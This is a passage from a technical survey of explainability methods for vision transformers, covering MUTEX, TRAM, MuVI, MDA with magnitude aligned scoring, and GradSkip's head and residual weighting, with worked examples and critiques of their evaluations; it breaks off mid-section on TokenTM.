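MUTEX, short for Multiplex Transformer Explainer, also hides parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes, but unlike ViT-CX, it gets its masks from the attention matrices. *Multiplex Network-Based Representation of Vision Transformers for Visual Explainability* (Marchetti, Traini et al., 2025) combines attention with masking because each can make up for a weakness in the other. Attention weights show which patches exchange information, but not whether the exchange affects the prediction. Masking measures that effect but needs a good choice of regions to hide, and the ViT-CX ablation showed that random masks are a poor choice even in large numbers.

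### Attention as a multiplex network

A network consists of nodes connected by edges. In a multiplex network, several layers share the same nodes but have different edges. *Multilayer networks*, a paper on their use in biomedicine, describes each layer as one aspect of the connection between the nodes. For example, the nodes could be a company's employees, with friendships as the edges in one layer and shared projects in another, so two people might be connected in the first layer but not in the second.

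A ViT fits this description quite naturally. The patches are the same throughout the model, and each attention layer relates them differently. If the heads are averaged, the edge from patch $i$ to patch $j$ in layer $l$ has the weight

$$w^{(l)}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. On ViT-B/16, that gives 196 nodes and twelve layers of edges.

The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every patch has an edge to every other patch in every layer. All the information is in the weights, so a method must either use a measure that accounts for them or discard the weak edges first.

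Rollout and TAM start from the same attention matrices but multiply them, which leaves a single set of scores for the whole model. A multiplex network keeps the layers separate, so a group of patches that are closely connected in only one layer can still be detected. It also treats a patch as the same node in every layer. As with the masks in ViT-CX, this makes sense only if a token in a late layer still represents its own part of the image.

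### Four patches and two layers

A small example shows how such a network can supply masks. It uses the simplest choice at each step and illustrates the general idea, not MUTEX's exact algorithm. Patch p1 shows a dog's head, p2 its body, p3 some grass and p4 a street sign. The class token is left out. Each row shows how one patch divides its attention:

| Row | to p1 | to p2 | to p3 | to p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
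| Layer 1, p1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, p2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, p3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, p4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, p1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, p2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, p3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, p4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

One simple measure of a node's importance is its strength, here the total attention it receives from the other patches:

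$$k^{(l)}_j = \sum_{i \neq j} w^{(l)}_{ij}$$

In layer 1, the strengths of p1 to p4 are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. In layer 2, they are 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.7. Suppose each layer's mask shows its two strongest patches and hides the rest. Layer 1's mask then shows the whole dog (p1 and p2), and layer 2's mask shows the dog's head and the sign (p1 and p4).

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 under the first mask and 0.4 under the second. Averaging the probabilities of the masks that show each patch, which is the coverage correction from ViT-CX, gives these scores:

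| Patch | Total strength | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| p1 (head) | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| p2 (body) | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| p3 (grass) | 0.6 | 0 (never shown) |
| p4 (sign) | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The masks rank the sign below both parts of the dog. Attention alone would rank it first, because every patch attends to it in layer 2. Keeping the layers separate also matters, because adding up the strengths first would produce a single mask with p4 and p1, and the classifier would never receive the dog's head and body together.

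The attention weights do not depend on the class, so neither do masks made from them alone. The scores can still depend on the class through the probabilities. If "street sign" has probability 0.02 under the first mask and 0.5 under the second, then for that class p4 scores 0.5, p1 scores 0.26 and p2 scores 0.02.

The example also has two weaknesses. The head scores lower than the body only because it shares a mask with the sign, although the head may be responsible for the entire 0.4. More masks could correct this. The second weakness is harder to fix. The grass scores zero because neither layer selected it, so its importance was never tested. Masking can correct attention when it selects an irrelevant patch, but it can't do much about a relevant patch that attention misses. This is a real risk for any method that derives its masks from attention, since a patch with a small attention weight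 can still contribute a lot through a long value vector.

### Does the network help, or only the masking?

Marchetti and colleagues compared MUTEX with existing attribution methods on a subset of ImageNet and on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images. They also studied its hyperparameters, ran an ablation and examined individual heatmaps. BloodMNIST is a useful second test because its images look very different from ImageNet photographs, but it has no boxes around the cells, so the pointing game cannot be used on it.

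Separating the network's contribution from that of masking would require ablations that change one and keep the other. One version could keep the number, sizes and fill of the masks but choose the patches at random. Another could choose them from a single attention layer or from the average of all layers. If that version did as well as the full method, the multiplex structure would add nothing. A third could use the network's scores directly as the heatmap, without masking.

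Comparisons between complete methods partly answer this question. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, report insertion minus deletion scores on ViT-Base of 0.43 for MUTEX, 0.30 for RISE, which uses random masks, and 0.27 for TAM, which uses attention without masks. These scores are consistent with attention and masking working better together, but TIS scored 0.42 in the same test using masks from patch embeddings, with no network. The higher scores may therefore come from using masks that follow the contents of the image, whether those masks are made from attention or embeddings.

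The network may still help find good masks in fewer attempts, which would explain why MUTEX needed about an eighteenth of the compute that TIS did. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two methods also hide patches differently. All four researchers who developed MUTEX also worked on the comparison, and the method has had little independent testing.

The same four researchers have published two related methods that change one part of the design. *Explaining Vision Transformers Through Similarity-based Graphs* (Marchetti, Traini and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph for each layer from the similarity of the patch embeddings instead of from attention. It follows paths through the graph from particular patches, turns them into binary masks, and combines the masks from all layers, correcting for coverage. They report good insertion and deletion scores on ViT-Base and DeiT-Base.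 Comparing the method with MUTEX, using the same number of masks, would help test Xie and colleagues' conjecture that embeddings are a better source of explanations than attention weights.

The other method, GradMask, uses the class earlier, when it makes the masks. It computes the gradients of the class output with respect to the queries, keys and values in each attention layer, makes binary masks from them, and weights each mask by the model's confidence (*Integrating Gradient and Mask-based Approaches for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Marchetti, Traini and colleagues, 2025). These masks take account of the value vectors and, unlike masks based only on attention, can differ from class to class. The paper's ablation found that combining gradients with masks was important. That supports using the model's internal values to choose the masks, but it doesn't show that a multiplex network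 is a good way to do so.

### TRAM and MuVI

Before MUTEX, *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) also mapped the attention matrices of all layers to a graph, to explain predictions from tabular data. In 2025 the MUTEX researchers also used a multilayer network to make ViTs faster.

Their method for this, TRAM (Token Reduction via an Attention-based Multilayer network), removes tokens the model can do without. *Efficient Token Pruning in Vision Transformers Using an Attention-Based Multilayer Network* (Marchetti, Traini and colleagues, 2025) defines a new centrality measure, a score for how important a node is within the network, and uses it to decide which tokens to keep. Most ViTs need no further training afterwards. In tests on several image datasets, TRAM reduced computation while the models remained accurate.

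This is some evidence that the structure of an attention network reflects which tokens the model's output depends on. If the centrality scores were meaningless, removing the lowest-ranked tokens should do more damage. The test resembles negative perturbation.

But a token can be safe to remove and still matter to the prediction. By the middle of the network, a patch may already have passed its information to other tokens, so dropping it from then on would have little effect even if the patch was decisive. Two tokens may also contain nearly the same information, so the model needs only one. A pruning method then has good reason to discard the other, but an attribution map should give both patches a high score. An earlier pruning method, *Zero-TPrune* (Wang, 2024), ranks tokens by importance using a weighted form of PageRank on the attention graph, then also considers how similar they are when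 deciding which to prune.

MuVI (Multilayer network-based Visual Interpreter) applies the network idea to convolutional networks. These have no attention matrices, so MuVI builds the multilayer network from feature maps (Cauteruccio, 2025, *A fine-grained approach for visual interpretability of convolutional neural networks*). It looks for paths through the most active areas of these maps and weights each path by the sum of the activations along it. The heaviest paths determine which pixels the heatmap highlights. MuVI uses all the layers, unlike GradCAM.

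Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, and adding them instead favours different paths. Suppose one path has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Both sum to 1, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25. When weights are added, one very active area can make up for a weak connection elsewhere on the path, even though little information may get through that connection.

MuVI scored 0.25 on insertion, 0.11 on deletion and 0.28 in the pointing game, so the highest point of the heatmap fell on the object in only 28% of cases. Its average drop was 51.22%, meaning the model lost about half its confidence when it was given only what the heatmap highlighted. Cauteruccio considers the results better overall than those of GradCAM and RISE, and comparable to those of Score-CAM. Unlike MUTEX, MuVI takes its heatmap directly from the paths, so it has no masking step that could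 lower the score of an area that is highly active but has little effect on the prediction.

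## MDA: building the map from the tests that score it

*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) introduces MDA, which builds the map from the insertion and deletion tests because researchers already judge maps by them. With ViT-CX and MUTEX, researchers use these tests only to evaluate the finished map. MDA searches for an order of patches that does well on both tests, then gives each patch a magnitude that suits a third test. It does not propagate relevance.

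Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, had already asked the same question about text classifiers. They call a test "solvable" if a search can find the explanation that scores best on it. They searched for word orders that did well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the text versions of deletion and insertion. On a sentiment classifier, their search reached a combined score of 0.720. The best of five standard methods, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, scored 0.649. Zhou and Shah's method is also driven directly by the tests that assess it, although Walker and colleagues call MDA the first such method. Zhou and Shah's software also handles images. MDA adds a search suited to the patches of a ViT and a way of setting magnitudes.

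### Finding the order

MDA starts from a blurred copy of the image. It tries unblurring each remaining patch in turn, keeps the one that gives the highest class probability, and repeats. If $x_k$ is the image after $k$ patches and $x_k + i$ is the same image with patch $i$ also restored, the next patch is

$$i_{k+1} = \arg\max_{i}\; p_c(x_k + i)$$

This phase ends when the probability reaches 90% of its value for the original image. Over 100 images, reaching that threshold took an average of 48 of the 196 patches on ViT-B/16 and 6.5 of the 49 on ViT-B/32, the Base model with 32 × 32 pixel patches.

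The deletion test determines the order of the remaining patches. Starting from the full image and repeatedly removing the patch that lowers the probability most would work badly when more than one part of the image is enough for the prediction. Suppose a photograph has three patches, a dog's head, its body and some grass, and either the head or the body alone is enough for a probability of 0.9. Removing any single patch leaves the probability at 0.9, so the first step gives no basis for choosing between them.

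MDA therefore runs deletion backwards. It starts from a black image and adds the patch that gives the lowest class probability, then the next lowest, and so on. Reversing this sequence gives the deletion order. The patches from the insertion phase stay at the top. In the dog example, insertion might select the head and then stop. Reversed deletion adds the grass before the body, so the final order is head, body, grass. Insertion alone gives no basis for ranking the body above the grass.

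Both phases are greedy. They choose the best next patch without looking further ahead, so they can miss patches that only work together. Suppose the probability is 0.2 with only patch a or only patch b visible, 0.3 with only c, 0.9 with a and b, 0.35 with c and either of the others, and 0.95 with all three. MDA would choose the order c, a, b, which averages 0.53 over the three steps, while the order a, b, c averages 0.68.

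Zhou and Shah used beam search, which keeps several partial orders at once. Keeping two would be enough to find the better order here. On their sentences, which averaged 19 words, keeping 100 partial orders instead of one raised the combined score only from 0.697 to 0.720. Greedy search may therefore lose little in practice, though an image with 196 patches has many more possible orders.

### The search starts from another method's map

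A full search on ViT-B/16 would need 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs of the model for each image. MDA instead ranks the patches using a map from Bidirectional Attention, the successor to TAM. At each insertion step it tries only the 28 highest-ranked patches that remain (twice the width of the grid), and at each deletion step only the 28 lowest-ranked. This cuts the number of runs to about 5,100, which still take around 13 seconds.

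The shortcut makes MDA partly dependent on the model's internals, because Bidirectional Attention uses attention weights and gradients. Only the slow version, which has no starting map, works without internal information. Walker and colleagues list this independence among MDA's advantages, but their main results come from the fast version. In a 48-step insertion phase, MDA cannot select a patch that Bidirectional Attention ranks 76th or lower, however much that patch would raise the probability.

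The MDA paper compares seven starting maps, and no starting map, on three images. The results look broadly similar, although less so on the second image than on the first. The paper gives no scores for this comparison. It was run on ViT-B/32, where each step tries 14 of 49 patches, or 29%. On ViT-B/16, each step tries only 14% of the patches, so the starting map affects the result more.

### Magnitude aligned scoring

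Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to every pixel's score would brighten the whole background of a heatmap without changing either result. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) proposed magnitude aligned scoring (MAS) to address this in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*. Walker and Ewetz worked on both MAS and MDA.

MAS follows the usual insertion or deletion procedure but compares two curves. The model response, $\mathrm{MR}_k$, is the class probability after $k$ steps, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The density response, $\mathrm{DR}_k$, is the share of the map's total attribution that belongs to the pixels inserted so far. The gap between them is the alignment penalty:

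$$\mathrm{DR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |A_i|}{\sum_{i} |A_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{AP}_k = \left|\mathrm{MR}_k - \mathrm{DR}_k\right|$$

For insertion, the MAS score is the area under the model response minus the area under the penalty. For deletion, where lower is better, the density response falls from 1 to 0 and the penalty is added.

One example in the MAS paper compares two maps of a warplane. The first is noisy and scores 0.992 on ordinary insertion, while the second is much cleaner and scores 0.975. Their alignment penalties are 0.183 and 0.067, so under MAS the noisy map scores 0.809 and the clean one 0.908.

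Walker, Simon and colleagues also tested whether MAS ranks maps in the same order from one image to the next. On ViT-B/16 with ImageNet, the agreement was 0.49 for MAS insertion and 0.13 for ordinary insertion, where 1 is perfect. MAS is therefore more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because a test that always gave higher scores to concentrated maps would also be consistent.

### Turning the order into magnitudes

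The alignment penalty is zero when the two curves are identical. Each patch's score would then be the amount by which the response rose when that patch appeared. But insertion and deletion usually give different response curves, and one set of scores can't match both. MDA turns the deletion curve upside down so that it also rises, and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{MR}^{\text{mean}} = \frac{\mathrm{MR}^{\text{ins}} + (1 - \mathrm{MR}^{\text{del}})}{2}$$

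The average is useful when evidence is redundant. In the dog example, with probabilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the insertion curve is (0, 1, 1, 1), because the head alone is enough. The inverted deletion curve is (0, 0, 1, 1), because the probability falls only when both the head and the body are gone. The average is (0, 0.5, 1, 1), which gives the head and body 0.5 each and the grass 0, whereas insertion alone would give everything to the head.

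SHAP, a method based on game theory, would divide the credit in the same way. It estimates a patch's average contribution across many orders of patches, though Walker and colleagues wrongly describe it as trying every order and choosing the one that scores best. MDA uses a single order, from both ends. This requires less computation, but a patch can get a high score because it happened to help at one particular step.

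Another problem is that the order requires the steps in the averaged curve to get smaller, but they may not. Suppose three patches give the curve (0, 0.75, 0.75, 1). Their raw scores are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, so the third patch ranks above the second. Insertion on this map would therefore use a different order from the one MDA found.

To prevent this, MDA replaces the curve with the closest one whose steps never grow, which is to say a concave curve. If $D_k$ is the new curve and $N$ the number of patches, MDA solves

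$$\min_D \; \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\left(D_k - \mathrm{MR}^{\text{mean}}_k\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{k+1} - D_k \le D_k - D_{k-1},$$

with $D_0 = 0$, $D_N = 1$ and every value between 0 and 1. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with reliable solvers. For the three patches the solution is (0, 0.70, 0.85, 1), with steps of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15.

The second and third patches are now tied. MDA breaks the tie by increasing each step according to its place in the order:

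$$A_i = \Delta D_i\left(1 + \frac{N-i}{N}\right), \qquad \Delta D_i = D_i - D_{i-1}$$

The final scores are about 1.17, 0.20 and 0.15. If the averaged curve is the model response, their mean alignment penalty is 0.043. Three equal scores would have a penalty of 0.125, and the concave curve without the tie-break would have a penalty of 0.038.

The second patch now scores higher than the third, even though adding the second didn't raise the response and adding the third raised it by 0.25. That can be reasonable if the third patch helped only because the second was already visible, but it would be misleading if the second contributed nothing. The final scores don't distinguish between these cases. They are also never negative, so MDA can't show that a patch counted against the class.

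The tie-break's effect on the penalty depends more on the shape of the response curve than on the number of patches, although Walker and colleagues say the effect is small when there are many patches. If the response rose in a straight line, the tie-break would cause a mean penalty of about 0.056 however many patches there were. When the first few patches account for most of the rise, they all get a multiplier close to 2, and the effect largely cancels out. The tie-break also can't separate patches whose steps are exactly zero.

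### Sparse and dense maps

MAS favours sparse maps, because a few patches usually produce most of the rise in probability. Some users may prefer to see everything on the object that the model could have used. MDA has a setting, $\gamma$, that moves between the two. The dense map replaces every sparse score of at least 0.005 with a score based only on the patch's rank, $(N-i)/N$. The final map is a mixture:

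$$A^{\gamma} = (1-\gamma)\,A^{\text{sparse}} + \gamma\,A^{\text{dense}}$$

For example, a patch that ranks tenth out of 196 with a sparse score of 0.02 has a dense score of 0.95, so it gets 0.48 at $\gamma = 0.5$. A patch with a sparse score of 0.004 keeps that score at every value of $\gamma$. On ViT-B/16, nearly 60 patches per image pass the threshold. Changing $\gamma$ requires no further runs of the model, so a user can compare several values after a single search.

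The map for a photograph of an elephant spreads as $\gamma$ rises, while the map for a photograph of a spider hardly changes. Walker and colleagues conclude that the model needs only the elephant's tusks but all of the spider. This slightly overstates the result, because the rest of the elephant is blurred but still there during insertion. The test shows that sharp tusks are enough when combined with a blurred elephant, but not that they would be enough alone.

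On 100 images with ViT-B/16, moving from the sparse to the dense map lowered insertion from 0.864 to 0.812 and raised deletion from 0.259 to 0.350. This is unexpected because the dense formula leaves the patch order almost unchanged, so $\gamma$ should barely affect either score. This is probably because the tests rank pixels, not patches. If enlarging the map to full size blends the scores of neighbouring patches, the sizes of those scores affect the order of the pixels between them.

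### Insertion against deletion

An ablation varied the point at which MDA switches from insertion to deletion. At one extreme insertion sets the whole order, and at the other deletion does. These are the results for 100 images on ViT-B/16:

| Version | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | 0.888 | 0.501 | 0.387 |
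| Deletion only | 0.710 | 0.151 | 0.559 |
| Both, switching at 90% | 0.864 | 0.259 | 0.605 |

No single order gives the best score on both tests. Using insertion alone improves the combined version's insertion score by only 0.024 but makes its deletion score nearly twice as high, which is worse. Once the class probability is high, placing the remaining evidence early does little to improve the insertion score, so that evidence can end up late in the order, where it keeps the probability up during the deletion test. The combined version is a sensible compromise, but this compromise explains why MDA does not have the best deletion score in its paper's main comparison.

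The fill also affects the order. In a case study of one image, Walker and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion searches with both blurred and black backgrounds, and each combination gave a different order. An MDA map is therefore specific to its two fills. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found a related problem in scoring. It ranked attribution methods on a ViT using nine fills, and the deletion ranking depended too much on the fill to be reliable. The insertion ranking was only slightly unstable.

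Some of the conflict between insertion and deletion may come from MDA's search. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) introduces AHA, which also optimises the two tests, but by training a separate network to produce the maps. Training needs gradients, and sorting pixels has none, so AHA replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation. On the 5,000 images and with the fills that Walker and colleagues used, AHA scored 0.862 on insertion and 0.147 on deletion, while MDA scored 0.856 and 0.232. AHA has more freedom because it ranks individual pixels, while MDA ranks 196 patches. Even so, a good insertion score doesn't require a deletion score as high as MDA's.

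Another approach, used in *Less is More* (2025), starts from an existing map and greedily selects a small set of image regions. The paper reports insertion and deletion results on large ViT and Swin models.

MDA's deletion scores for ViT-tiny, a much smaller model, are inconsistent. The score is 0.241 in the main table (5,000 images) but 0.140 in the ablation (100 images). The small sample could explain some of the difference, but the same comparison gives gaps of only 0.027 and 0.006 for the other two models.

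The main table also looks odd. For every method except ViT-CX, the deletion score is 0.009 to 0.011 higher on ViT-tiny than on ViT-B/16, and the insertion scores differ by at most 0.008. Models of such different sizes would not normally produce such similar results for seven methods. A mix-up between the models would explain both oddities, but the tables aren't enough to confirm it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the ViT-tiny results are weak evidence for or against MDA.

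### The circularity objection

A method that searches for high insertion scores will tend to get them, whether or not its maps are accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies the law to explanations. A score might be valid for the methods that exist when researchers first check it, but it can become less valid as they build new methods mainly to raise it.

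Two papers give evidence that this can happen with tests of this kind. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a text model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. They exploited the fact that text with words removed looks unlike ordinary text. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that image maps optimised for insertion can score highly by exploiting the model. MDA has less room to do this because it can only reorder whole patches, but it could still do so.

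Walker and colleagues reply that MDA also does well on tests it did not optimise. They report these results for ViT-B/32:

| Test | MDA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mAP | 0.796 | 0.758 (Transformer Attribution) |
| Segmentation, intersection over union | 0.702 | 0.653 (Bidirectional Attention) |
| Segmentation, F1 | 0.487 | 0.491 (Bidirectional Attention) |
| Positive perturbation (lower is better) | 0.122 | 0.124 (Bidirectional Attention) |
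| Negative perturbation | 0.789 | 0.741 (TIS) |
| Monotonicity | 0.820 | 0.798 (GradCAM) |

MDA comes first on five of the six tests. This is a fair answer to the claim that it can do well only on its own targets, but the tests vary a lot in how independent they are of those targets.

Positive perturbation is closely related to deletion, and negative perturbation to insertion, because an order that quickly produces a high class probability will usually produce the right label quickly too. Consistent with this, MDA has a clear lead on negative perturbation, since its search works best on insertion, but leads by only 0.002 on positive perturbation.

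MDA's lead also disappears in a larger test by Schinagl and colleagues, who repeated the accuracy tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three fills: black, the mean colour and a blurred copy. On ViT-B/32, TIS beat MDA on both positive and negative perturbation with every fill. Averaged over the fills, the difference between the two scores was 0.504 for TIS and 0.453 for MDA. Schinagl and colleagues were promoting a different competitor to MDA, so they had no obvious reason to favour TIS.

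They also used ROAD, a test that replaces removed regions with a noisy estimate based on the surrounding pixels, so that the outline of the removed area reveals less. On ViT-B/16, with the 5,000 images from the MDA paper, TIS scored 0.543 and MDA 0.498. On the same images, MDA had led by 0.624 to 0.565 on insertion minus deletion, but that comparison used the same fills as MDA's search, a blurred background for insertion and a black one for deletion. At least some of MDA's advantage therefore depends on being scored with the fills it was optimised for.

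Monotonicity is even less independent. It measures whether the class probability keeps rising as patches are added to a blurred image in order of attribution. The insertion test uses the same kind of sequence, so MDA has in effect already optimised monotonicity. A more basic flaw is that the test can score a random order above a good explanation. When Zhou and Shah examined a version that adds the least important words first, a random order scored 0.599, better than any real method. A good explanation ranks words that oppose the prediction lowest, so the probability falls when they are added and rises only later. A random order mixes them in with the other words, which tends to give a steadier rise.

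Walker and colleagues add the most important patches first, so the fall would come at the end, but the problem is the same. Their results suggest this, because GradCAM, the weakest method on both perturbation tests, ranks second on monotonicity, while TIS ranks last. They used only 100 images and did not compare against a random order.

Segmentation is the best part of the reply, because MDA's search doesn't use outlines drawn by people. However, Walker and colleagues chose $\gamma$ based on the segmentation scores. They justify this by saying that $\gamma$ plays the same role as the cut-off that decides which pixels belong to the object. The other methods used the standard cut-off, the mean of the map, and had no setting adjusted on the test images. Choosing $\gamma$ this way is hard to reconcile with their statement that MDA needs no parameter tuning.

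The choice of $\gamma$ considerably affects MDA's lead. With the $\gamma$ that gives the best F1 score, MDA leads on F1 by 0.504 to 0.491, but its lead shrinks from 0.038 to 0.002 on mAP and from 0.049 to 0.008 on intersection over union. MDA is still ahead on all three measures at this setting, so tuning doesn't account for the whole result. Choosing $\gamma$ on separate images would show how much of the lead comes from tuning.

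AHA, which has no such setting, scored 0.790 on mAP and 0.667 on intersection over union in the same test. This gives some support to the idea that optimising insertion and deletion produces maps that follow objects well. But AHA builds its maps from the features of DINOv3, a large vision model that may already separate objects from their backgrounds, so its scores may partly reflect those features rather than the optimisation.

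Schinagl and colleagues also scored each map on a model it wasn't made for. When maps that MDA had optimised for ViT-B/32 were scored on ViT-B/16, insertion minus deletion fell by 24%, from 0.624 to 0.473. In the other direction it fell by 14%. The drops for AHA were smaller, at about 9% and 6%. This could mean that MDA exploits quirks of one model. The two models may also rely on different evidence, in which case even a faithful map should lose some of its score on the other. Maps made from 32-pixel patches are also coarser, which could explain the larger drop from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16.

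A better check is to train a model whose evidence is known in advance. Zhou and Shah did this by giving film reviews random labels and then inserting words or sentences that revealed the label, so only the inserted text was useful for predicting it. Their search and LIME both found single inserted words perfectly. When sentences were inserted for both labels, the search did slightly worse than LIME (0.67 against 0.72), but when they were inserted for only one label, it did better (0.92 against 0.84). In a third version, which replaced common words such as "a" and "the", SHAP did best. Optimising the tests therefore gave explanations about as good as those of established methods, although the optimised scores had suggested a larger lead.

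In a small experiment, Schinagl and colleagues retrained a ViT on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a white circle. AHA's first maps missed the circle because its network had been trained on the original model, but a few more optimisation steps on the retrained model moved the attribution towards the circle. MDA runs a new search for each image, so it might find such a shortcut straight away, unless Bidirectional Attention ranked the circle too low for the search to try it.

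## Which parts of a transformer block should carry relevance

Attention weights are only one part of a transformer block, which also contains value vectors, a residual connection, layer normalisation and an MLP. Tracing relevance through the layers requires choosing how to combine the heads, how much relevance to assign to the residual connection, whether to include the tokens' content, and how to take gradients through the softmax and the normalisation.

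### Equal or weighted heads

Rollout and TAM average the heads in each layer with equal weight. The methods of Chefer and colleagues multiply each attention weight by a gradient before averaging, so a head that barely affects the class score counts for little. Bidirectional Attention gives each head a single importance weight. GradSkip, which Buratti and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses one weight per head, but bases it on the gradients and the shape of the attention.

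GradSkip needs one forward and one backward pass. It uses only the patch tokens and drops the class token. In each layer it records the token vectors $O$, the gradients $\nabla O$ of the class output and the attention matrices, then rescales the gradients so that their overall size is the same in every layer. Its first measure of a head $q$, called gradient flow, adds up the gradient lengths of the tokens that the head attends to:

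$$g_q = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{q,ij}\,\lVert \nabla O_j\rVert$$

If a head's $g_q$ is below a quarter of the largest in its layer, GradSkip sets it to zero. The second measure is the Gini coefficient of the head's attention weights, which is 0 when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when a few are much larger than the rest. GradSkip scales each measure to sum to one over the heads, which gives $\tilde g_q$ and $\tilde s_q$, and mixes them:

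$$\omega_q = \alpha\,\tilde g_q + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde s_q, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Suppose two heads have gradient flows of 3 and 0.6 and Gini coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold is 0.75, so the second head's flow becomes zero. The final weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The threshold is meant to filter out noisy heads, but a filtered head still keeps the part of its weight that comes from the Gini coefficient.

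These are the insertion minus deletion scores on ViT-Base for different mixtures, with the mean colour as the fill:

| Mixture | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Sparsity only (α = 0) | 0.33 |
| α = 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.45 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Gradient flow only (α = 1) | 0.35 |

The mixture clearly beats either measure alone. However, the table has no row for weighting all heads equally, the practice that GradSkip is supposed to improve on. The sparsity-only row may come close to equal weighting. If the Gini coefficients in a layer ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the most focused head would count only 1.5 times as much as the most diffuse one. In that case, weighting the heads differently would improve the result by up to about 0.12.

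In a separate test, Buratti and colleagues found that using only the quarter of heads with the highest Gini coefficients raised insertion minus deletion by 0.264 on average compared with using all heads, while using only the lowest quarter reduced it by 0.091. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.2, but they support the idea that focused heads are more useful. It is odd that GradSkip doesn't discard the diffuse heads, since the gain from doing so was more than half the size of its final score.

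The evidence is also weaker because Buratti and colleagues tuned α and the threshold on ImageNet validation images, using the same scores that they report as results. Moving either setting one step away from its best value lowers the score by 0.03 to 0.08, enough to put GradSkip behind MUTEX's 0.43.

The name "gradient flow" also overstates what the first measure captures. The measure uses the same token gradients for every head and ignores the value vectors, so a head that barely changes the tokens can score as high as one that changes them a lot. Because lengths have no sign, it can't distinguish a head that supports the class from one that opposes it.

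### The share of the residual connection

Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, and TAM does the same below the last layer. Transformer Attribution and the generic method add an identity matrix to the gradient-weighted attention. Because gradients can be any size, the balance between the residual connection and attention in these two methods depends on the scale of the gradients, not on any measurement of the two paths.

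GradSkip estimates the share separately for each image and layer:

$$\beta^l = \frac{\sum \left|\nabla O^l \cdot O^l\right|}{\sum\left(\left|\nabla O^l\cdot O^l\right| + \left|\nabla O^l\cdot O^{l-1}\right|\right)}, \qquad R^{l-1} = \beta^l\,(\tilde W^l)^{\top} R^l + (1-\beta^l)\,R^l$$

The sums run over all patches and vector entries. $R^l$ contains the patches' relevance, and $\tilde W^l$ is the head-weighted attention matrix, adjusted for token lengths and scaled so each row sums to one. With $\beta^l = ½$, this would be TAM's half-and-half step.

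Buratti and colleagues call the term with $O^l$ the main path and define $O^l$ as the output of the block. In a standard ViT that output is the block's input plus an update, so the "main path" already contains the residual. The effect is easy to see with a single token that has only one entry and a gradient of 1:

| Block input | Update | Output | GradSkip's share for the main path | Share based on the update |
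|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | −9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Buratti and colleagues want most of the relevance to go through the residual connection when a block barely changes its input, but their formula sends only about half of it that way. When the update nearly cancels the input, the block has changed the token drastically, yet the formula gives the main path only 9% of the relevance. Replacing $O^l$ with $O^l - O^{l-1}$ in the main-path term would fix both problems.

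Other parts of the published formulas look wrong. The attention matrix multiplies each row by the gradient length of the attending token, but scaling the row to sum to one removes that factor. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the classifier ignores the patch tokens, so their gradients are zero and GradSkip's starting relevance would be zero divided by zero. The code, which Buratti and colleagues plan to release after publication, presumably reads the tokens at an earlier point and may also calculate the residual share differently.

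GradSkip's ablations change only the head weights, so there is no direct evidence that the residual rule improves its scores. TAM's ablations don't isolate the residual share either.

Gradient × Input scores each value by multiplying it by its gradient, and it needs no special rule for the residual addition. The block's input and its update receive the same gradient, so each one's score is its own value times that gradient. *HiLRP* handles residual connections this way. The split is specific to each token and accounts for signs, but it can produce very large shares that nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues introduced their normalisation to avoid this problem.

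### What the tokens contain

A small attention weight can still have a large effect if it multiplies a long value vector. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, address this with TokenTM, which adjusts each attention weight for how the layer changes the token. They write an attention head's value and output projections as a single transformation that turns token $E_j$ into $\tilde E_j$. The token's weight depends on the change in its length and direction:

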